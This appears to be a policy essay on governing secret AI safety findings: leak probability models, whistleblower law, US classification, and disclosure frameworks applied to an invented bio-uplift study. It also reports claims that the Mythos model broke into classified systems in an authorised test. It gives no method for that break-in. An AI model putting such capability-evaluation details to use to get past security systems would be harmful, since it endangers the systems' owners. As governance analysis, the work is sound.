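| Route | Example | What a marking can do |
|---|---|---|
| Insider leak | Teixeira | Tell readers the rules, help colleagues spot a breach and make ignorance a poor excuse |
| Misconfigured system | Anthropic's drafts | Nothing, unless the software reads the marking and blocks publication |
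| Theft | The Mercor data | Little by itself, though it can require encryption or fewer copies |
| Deliberate whistleblowing | An employee reports a hidden danger | Affect which disclosures are lawful, but rarely deter someone convinced that the secret hides wrongdoing |

Teixeira's photographs showed the classification markings, so he knew what he was posting. The group that reached Mythos used an insider's access and stolen information, neither of which depended on anyone misreading a label.

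Officials can also reveal a finding openly. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* reports that Senator Mark Warner told a congressional hearing that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Warner said he had heard this from the director of the NSA. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* adds that this was an authorised test and that the NSA had issued no statement. There is no evidence that Warner broke a rule, and the Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in its proceedings. But the public got an alarming headline without the study design, so it cannot tell how many systems the NSA tested or what counted as breaking in.

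### A simple model of leaks

Suppose *n* people know a secret for *t* years, and each has the same chance *p* of leaking it in any one year. The chance that one person gets through a year without leaking is 1 − *p*. If people act independently, the chance that all of them stay quiet for the whole period is (1 − *p*)^(*nt*), so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*).

Assume, for illustration, that each person with access has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking the information each year. The chance of a leak over two years is then about 4% with 20 people, 33% with 200 and 50% with about 350. If 20 people at each of Project Glasswing's roughly 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview, the chance of a leak within one year would be 63% at the same rate.

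Real groups differ from this model in several ways:

- People are not equally likely to leak, and their behaviour is not independent. If half of all organisations never leak and the other half have a *p* of 0.002, the average is still 0.001, but the average chance of a leak for groups of 200 over two years falls from 33% to 28%.
- Groups change size. People who leave a project still know the secret, so *n* should include them.
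- The formula treats all leaks alike, although a leaked headline usually does less harm than a leaked transcript.
- It leaves out theft and accidents that don't depend on how many people know.

The last omission matters most for short access lists. If *s* is the chance that systems expose the file in a given year, the chance of a leak becomes 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*)(1 − *s*)^*t*. With an invented *s* of 5%, the two-year figures rise to about 13% for 20 people and 40% for 200. Cutting the list from 20 people to five would only lower the chance to 11%, so an organisation with a 20-person list would do better to fix its systems.

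### Estimates of *p*

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used three exposed scandals to estimate *p*, the chance that any one conspirator leaks the secret in a given year, in order to judge whether large conspiracies could stay hidden. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least a half by the time each scandal came out, and calculated *p* from that.

| Scandal | People counted | Years hidden | Estimated *p* per year |
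|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA's PRISM surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0000041 |
| The Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0000042 |
| Unsound forensic science at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

The illustrative 0.001 is about four times the highest of these values and about 245 times the lowest. For 200 people over two years, the formula above gives a chance of about 0.2% with the lowest value and 9% with the highest. Grimes used a slightly different formula, which treats the whole group's yearly chance of a leak as a steady rate. With a *p* of 0.001, it gives 30% for this group instead of 33%.

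The wide range is a reason not to trust any single value. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), the philosopher Kurtis Hagen objects that Grimes looked only at secrets that came out. Nobody can count the ones that did not, so this probably makes leaks seem more likely than they are. Hagen also objects that the three cases are very different, and that Grimes counted whole institutions rather than the people who could have known. Counting too many people makes leaks seem less likely than they are. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 staff knew about PRISM, Grimes's method would give a *p* of about 0.0004, a hundred times his figure. Grimes deliberately used high headcounts to get a cautious minimum.

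Hagen also discusses the philosopher M Dentith's objection that the people who exposed these scandals had not taken part in them. Hagen answers that they still worked inside the institutions. The objection matters less for AI findings, because anyone with access could reveal the secret, whether or not they helped to produce it.

In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016) also pointed out that Grimes had applied a formula for a constant rate to groups that shrink over time. Some of his curves therefore showed the chance of exposure falling, even though a leaked secret cannot become secret again. Another reader argued that three cases, one with an estimate more than 50 times the others, could not support a general value. The paper's editor, Chris Bauch, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the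 lowest. Grimes (2016) fixed the equations in *Correction*, and the results for groups of constant size did not change.

The formula is therefore better for comparing access lists than for predicting leaks. As long as the chance of a leak is small, a list with ten times as many people has roughly ten times the risk, whatever the exact value of *p*.

### Whistleblowing about findings

An employee who believes a company is hiding a dangerous test result may have legal protection, depending on whom they tell. California's SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53. Developers may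 not use contracts to prevent these reports. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern.

Someone who runs uplift studies would probably qualify for the Act's protection. A network engineer who came across the results might not, although other California law protects employees in general when they report suspected illegality. Outside evaluators such as METR's staff are not the developer's employees, so the Act doesn't protect them.

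The European Union's whistleblower rules are broader, covering contractors as well as employees. From August 2026, they also cover reports of AI Act violations. They protect some public disclosures, for instance when authorities fail to act on a report or the danger is imminent, but they do not override national rules on classified information. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect people who report AI dangers to federal authorities or Congress.

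People with security clearances have fewer protected ways to raise concerns about classified findings. Someone who thinks the NSA's assessment of a model hides a serious problem can go to an inspector general or, under set procedures, to the congressional intelligence committees. Federal law does not similarly protect giving the document to a journalist.

SB 53 does not protect disclosures to the press either, but AI company staff make them anyway. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who described a widening gap between the models' power and people's control over them. An employee with the same worry could take it to the attorney general, but a general fear might not meet the law's test of a specific and substantial danger.

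### Whether secrecy causes leaks

Some critics of secrecy think too much of it causes leaks. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, Supreme Court Justice Potter Stewart wrote that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified", because careless and cynical people stop respecting the system. Senator Moynihan's commission argued in 1997 that the government could protect its secrets better if it kept fewer. In the formula, excessive secrecy can raise *p* by making the rules look arbitrary. It can also raise *n*, because more people need access to restricted material to do ordinary work.

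In a 2024 open letter, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. They argued that until one existed, staff should be free to warn the public, provided they protected trade secrets.

Two of the scandals Grimes studied fit this argument. Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about the FBI's forensic work before he exposed it. Peter Buxtun went to the press about the Tuskegee study after managers did not take his concerns seriously. But the record would not include anyone who complained about some other secret, got no answer and stayed silent.

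Some people leak a secret in protest because they think the secrecy is unjustified, but Teixeira was sharing secrets with online friends. An internal complaints channel would not have stopped him. To prevent both kinds of leak, a company needs a complaints channel that staff trust and a way to notice when a technician starts reading uplift transcripts unrelated to their repair work.

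## One finding under each set of rules

The findings in these cases differed as much as the rules did, so it is hard to tell how much of each outcome was due to the rule. Applying every rule to the same invented finding makes the rules easier to compare.

### The invented study

Suppose an AI company wants to know whether its newest hosted model helps novices with a dangerous biological procedure. It recruits 40 people without laboratory training and gives them a harmless task that needs similar skills. It randomly assigns 20 to use the model with its safeguards switched off and 20 to use only web search. Nine people in the model group finish the task, compared with four in the search group.

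The success rates are 45% and 20%, so the ratio is 0.45/0.20 = 2.25. That looks alarming, but 13 successes are too few to rule out luck. Fisher's exact test measures how easily chance could produce the gap. Assume that the model made no difference and that the same 13 people would have finished in either group. The chance that random assignment put exactly *k* of them in the model group is

C(20, *k*) × C(20, 13 − *k*) / C(40, 13),

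where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. Adding up the chances for every *k* from 9 to 13 gives 8.8%. A gap at least this large in either direction would occur 17.6% of the time, and researchers usually want that figure to be below 5%.

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is

e^(ln 2.25 ± 1.96 × √(1/9 − 1/20 + 1/4 − 1/20)),

or about 0.83 to 6.1. The model may slightly reduce novices' chances or multiply them by six. Even if the true rates were exactly 45% and 20%, the company would need more than 50 people in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

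Suppose the company's notes also show that most of the model's help came at one stage. The task is harmless, so most of the file is less dangerous than the records of a real weapons test. The most sensitive sentence is probably the one explaining which dangerous step each harmless step stands for.

### Six rules side by side

The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), the Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers and California's law fit this study as it is. The other three rules apply only if one fact changes:

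- For US classification, a federal agency paid for the study.
- For Restricted Data, the task is about nuclear weapons.
- For coordinated disclosure, outside researchers ran the study and reported it to the company.

| | TLP | US classification | Restricted Data | Coordinated disclosure | FMF tiers | California's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline judgement | CLEAR: anyone | Public, unless an official can describe the damage | Public after Energy Department review | Company first, public by the deadline | Public, unless it exposes an unfixed weakness | Public, in summary |
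| Effect size and uncertainty | CLEAR: anyone | As for the headline | Public after review | Public by the deadline | Public on the same condition; study limitations always public | Summary of results, perhaps without the interval |
| Study design | GREEN: a named community | Probably public | Public after review, without weapon details | Public by the deadline | Outline public, details for trusted networks | Brief summary, with any outside evaluators' role |
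| Test items and answer keys | AMBER+STRICT: recipient's own staff who need them | Cleared people who need to know | People cleared for Restricted Data | Company, then public if needed to explain the flaw | One harmless sample public, the rest private | Company keeps them |
| Steps where the model helped or failed | AMBER+STRICT | Cleared people who need to know | People cleared for Restricted Data | Company, then public at the deadline | Trusted networks, or only those who must act | Company keeps them |
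| Elicitation method and transcripts | RED: individual recipients | Cleared people who need to know | People cleared for Restricted Data | Company, then public as far as needed to explain the flaw | Method for trusted networks; hours spent may be public | Company keeps them |
| Permitted uses | No limit inside the recipient's organisation | Lawful government work | Work the government has authorised | Repair and protection of users | Not specified | No limit on published text |
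| End of secrecy | When the source changes the label | A date or event, by default 10 years | When the department decides | At a deadline, often 30 to 90 days | For weaknesses, after a fix or a set time | No date |
| Enforcement | Loss of trust | Discipline, sometimes prosecution | Fines, prison, court orders | The finder can publish | None | Attorney general, up to $1 million |
| Appeal | Ask the source | Agency, then a panel from several agencies | Within the Energy Department | Ask the finder for more time | None | Complain to the attorney general |

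Another careful person could choose different TLP labels, because FIRST leaves the choice to the sender. An official could also classify more or less of the study than the table assumes.

Despite their different histories, five of the six sets of rules allow early release of the main finding but restrict the answer keys, the helpful steps and the transcripts to a few people. Coordinated disclosure is the exception, because the helpful steps would eventually come out at the deadline even if no one had made them harmless.

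The bigger differences are in the last two rows. The government's secrecy rules carry the heaviest penalties and have formal ways to object. The rules a company would use for its own study give outsiders very few ways to object. Someone who thinks the company is hiding too much can ask it to reconsider or, in California, write to the attorney general.

An uncertain result also gives the company room to choose how much to keep secret. Under the Frontier Model Forum's guide, how much a company should publish depends partly on whether the model has crossed a threshold. The study's interval, from 0.83 to 6.1, is too wide to show whether the model has. A company that wanted to publish little could stress the ratio of 2.25 and call the finding hazardous.

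### If the government wants to classify the result

If the company shows its study to a federal agency and an official there thinks it should be secret, the company can still keep its copy and publish it, because the White House's 2009 order does not cover a private study like this one.

The agency could repeat the test and classify its own result. A secret file might then contain nearly the same ratio as the company's website. A company engineer with a clearance who had read the secret file could not publicly confirm that the two ratios agreed.

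An agreement between the company and the agency could settle these questions in advance. Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, is a poor model for such an agreement because it does not specify who controls the test results.

California's law would still require a large developer to summarise its risk assessment in public. The law's redaction rules would let the company obey both laws. But if the company cited national security as the reason for a redaction, readers would learn that the finding was serious.

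A finding can also reach the federal government through California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the state may pass on reports of critical safety incidents. If the company had included the study in such a report, a federal agency might receive it from the state.

Classifying the study after publication would achieve little because readers would already have copies. Under the 2009 order, officials can reclassify information that the government has declassified and released only if they can reasonably recover it without drawing attention to it. That condition does not apply to a company's web page, but the practical problem is the same.

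An unclassified copy in an agency's files can be sought through freedom-of-information requests, and a colour label would not protect it. The company would have to rely on the exemption for confidential business information. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026) describes a Defense Department legislative proposal that would give the defence secretary a broader power to withhold Controlled Unclassified Information. Companies might share more under that protection, but the public could also lose access to findings that officials had marked without good reason.

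### If a foreign safety institute needs the result

Suppose Britain's AI Security Institute plans to test the same model and wants to know at which stage the model helped the novices. If export controls permit, the company can send its own notes to the institute with an AMBER+STRICT label. The Frontier Model Forum's guide would also allow this, because the trusted networks it describes include "relevant government agencies", without limiting these to the company's own country.

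If a US agency had classified the study, the institute would normally need that agency's consent, or a statute or presidential direction allowing the transfer. A NOFORN marking would make refusal the default. Sharing the nuclear version would be harder still. One provision of the U.S. Code lets the president authorise sharing certain weapons data with another country when necessary to account for nuclear weapons and materials, verify a treaty or set international classification standards. Testing an AI model is not one of these purposes, so the British testers would need another legal basis.

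Sharing in the opposite direction can make a result harder to publish. If the British institute gave a US agency its findings in confidence, the 2009 order would treat them as foreign government information and presume that a leak would damage national security. The same applies to a joint test that the two governments have agreed to keep confidential. An official could therefore classify a weak result from 40 novices more easily if a British team had helped produce it.

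The order lets agencies share foreign material with people who have no clearance but need to know the information, if the foreign government's own standard of protection allows it. An American engineer without a clearance might therefore be able to read a British finding but not a US agency's classified finding about the same model.

### A common cover sheet

None of the six rules does well in every row of the table, so a company might combine their better features on a cover sheet. For each part of the finding, the sheet would list who may read it, what they may do with it, when the limits end, who set them and how to object. The sheet could not override classification or freedom-of-information law, and it would bind only people who agreed to it. Each entry also has its own problems.

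**Marking parts instead of whole reports.** The 2009 order already tells agencies to mark which portions of a document are secret. If the company did the same, it could release its headline, interval and most of its design at once. Otherwise, everyone would have to handle the whole file under the rules for its most sensitive sentence.

Readers can sometimes work out a withheld part from the published ones. Suppose the company gives the ratio and the size of the groups but withholds the counts. With 20 people in each group, a ratio of 2.25 means the counts must be 9 and 4 or 18 and 8. If the company also reports that 13 people finished, readers can tell that the counts are 9 and 4. In this case the company should publish the counts, because 9 and 4 is weak evidence, while 18 and 8 would be strong (a gap that large would arise by chance about 0.2% of the time). But a similar deduction might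 reveal the stage at which the model helped.

Under the nuclear rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, officials never mark separate parts of a document whose secrecy comes from the collection as a whole. If facts are secret only in combination, officials give each marked portion the marking of the combination. This prevents readers from assembling the secret, but it also restricts harmless facts. The company could instead ask one expert to read all the public parts together before release, though the expert might miss a connection that an attacker would see.

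**Writing a tear line.** A tear line divides a restricted report from a version that readers may pass on. The 2009 order encourages something close to this, asking officials to put secret material in an addendum when it is only a small part of a document, or to write a version at the lowest possible level. The company's public version could be:

> Forty people without laboratory training attempted a harmless task that resembles a hazardous one. Nine of the 20 who used the model finished it, compared with four of the 20 who used only web search (ratio 2.25, 95% interval 0.83 to 6.1). The model's safeguards were off. The study was too small to show whether the model helps.

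The restricted version would add the stage, the link to the dangerous procedure, the prompts and the transcripts. The Frontier Model Forum's guide lets trusted networks learn that a model can be exploited without learning which model or how, which suggests an intermediate version.

Whoever writes the public version can slant it without lying. "Novices with the model succeeded more than twice as often" and "the study found no significant difference" are both accurate descriptions of the same 13 successes. Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) notes that California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a prosecutor would struggle to show that either sentence meets that standard. Before the study, the company could agree on a list of figures to publish, including the counts and the interval. It could also ask an outsider who had read both versions to say whether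 the public one was fair. The outsider would need the right to publish that opinion without the company's approval.

The restrictions on each part of this study need different end dates. The headline could become public after a year or when the company retires the model. The notes on the stage where the model helped could stay restricted until freely available models can give the same help. The sentence linking the harmless steps to the dangerous ones might need protection for much longer.

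People lose these distinctions when they combine documents. Under the 2009 order, an official who summarises several classified sources must use the longest classification period among them. If a summary drew on the invented study, with a one-year limit, and a weapons document with a 25-year limit, it would stay classified for 25 years.

Nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous detail will become harmless, and the company cannot take back an automatic release. Setting a review date instead is safer, but reviewers under no pressure may extend the secrecy every time. The U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* requires a "continuous review" of nuclear secrets, yet the Energy Department has to review its classification guides only every five years. A hosted model may be out of service long before that. The company could review its restrictions every six months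 and publish a one-sentence explanation whenever it extended one.

Reviews also cost money. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, Lauren Harper proposes that each agency spend 10% of its classification costs on declassification. The government's 2017 estimate of those costs was $18.4 billion, so 10% would be about $1.8 billion a year. AI companies have no comparable budget for reviewing old findings.

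**A named decision-maker.** Every original classification decision must identify the official who made it, by name and position or by personal identifier, and give a concise reason. The Frontier Model Forum's guide does not assign decisions to anyone in particular. If the company named one person, an evaluator who thought the interval should be public would know whom to ask.

Naming someone could make the company more secretive, though, because that person would face the same lopsided incentives as a government classifier. Harper would change these incentives in government by paying staff who successfully challenge a classification and fining the leaders of agencies that habitually classify too much. But the government would first have to identify those agencies. According to Harper, the Information Security Oversight Office counted 58,501 original classification decisions in 2017 and has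 published no government-wide figure since, because agencies' data were poor. A company has far fewer decisions to check, so a second person could review a random sample each quarter and report how often they disagreed with the first person.

**An appeal route.** An appeal is worth little if the person who hears it works in the office that made the decision or does not understand the finding. An Energy Department official makes the final decision on challenges to Restricted Data. Challenges to other classified information can go to the interagency appeals panel, which has no member from a health or science agency. A panel for the invented study would need at least a biologist and someone who understands model testing.

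Appeals are also slow. Someone who challenges a Restricted Data marking can go straight to the Energy Department's classification director at any time. But if they start with their own agency and it does not respond, they may have to wait 180 days before appealing. If the panel that hears appeals about other classified information rules against an agency, the agency's head can appeal to the president, and the information stays secret in the meantime. An appeal is therefore more useful for an answer key that will stay sensitive for years than for a headline about a model that the company may soon replace. It also doesn't help people who have never seen the finding, because they cannot explain what is wrong with the marking.

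**Vetted research access.** Eleven people in the model group failed. The counts do not show whether the model gave them bad advice or they lacked practical skill. Outside biologists could probably find out from the transcripts, as researchers did with the Active Site trial.

The 2009 order lets agencies waive the need-to-know requirement for historians, former presidents and some former senior officials, but it has no similar waiver for scientists who want to check a result. Agencies may also pass classified information to public health bodies, hospitals and private operators of critical infrastructure, but the recipients still need clearances, which few hospital virologists are likely to have. For unclassified findings, a company could set up its own supervised reading room with published criteria for admission. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed published criteria for the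 government's trusted partners, based on the functions they perform.

Vetting tends to favour people at well-known institutions, and a company may prefer reviewers who are unlikely to embarrass it. An independent body could choose the reviewers instead. No agency was willing to run such a channel for the bird flu papers, but having three people read one file would be a much smaller task. They would add little to the risk of a leak, though the company would have to trust them not to describe the helpful stage when they published their conclusions.

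### Deciding before training

All of these proposals apply only once a finding exists. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, argues that companies should share some information before they train a model. The paper builds on promises that 16 companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. The companies agreed to assess risks before and during training, as appropriate, and to be open about it unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They also agreed to give trusted bodies, such as their home governments, the details they could not publish.

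Belfield lists eight things that companies could share:

1. when training should begin and end
2. how much computing power it will use
3. what data the model will learn from, such as biological sequences
4. how capable the model should be, and whether it will approach a risk threshold
5. how the company will watch for dangerous abilities during training
6. where the computers are, who owns them and how they get their power
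7. how the company will protect the model from theft and sabotage
8. who will test the model, with what resources and for how long

Some of these items would help outsiders check the others. The computing power, data and length of training should roughly match the predicted ability, so a company that predicted a harmless model from an enormous training run would face questions. For security measures, Belfield suggests what amounts to a tear line, in which the company would tell the public that its protection is sufficient and tell its home government which of five standard security levels it has reached.

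The eighth item matters most for the invented study. If the company announced before training that it would run an uplift trial, readers would notice a missing result. Belfield thinks companies have little reason to object, since they usually name their testers after training anyway. Competition law should not prevent the announcement either, because the company would be telling the public or a government rather than a select group of rivals.

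The other items are harder because training dates, computing power and expected ability can reveal a company's costs and release plans. Belfield repeatedly concludes that companies must weigh the commercial cost against the benefit to society, but proposes no rule for doing so, which leaves the decision to the companies that bear that cost. The scheme also depends on companies trusting their home governments, and Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration in 2026 is a reason to doubt that they always will.

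Promising a trial does not guarantee an informative one, either. The company could announce an uplift study, run this one with 20 people per group, and learn very little. Belfield's list includes the resources that testers will have, so the announcement could state the number of participants. Statisticians could then object while the company still had time to recruit more.
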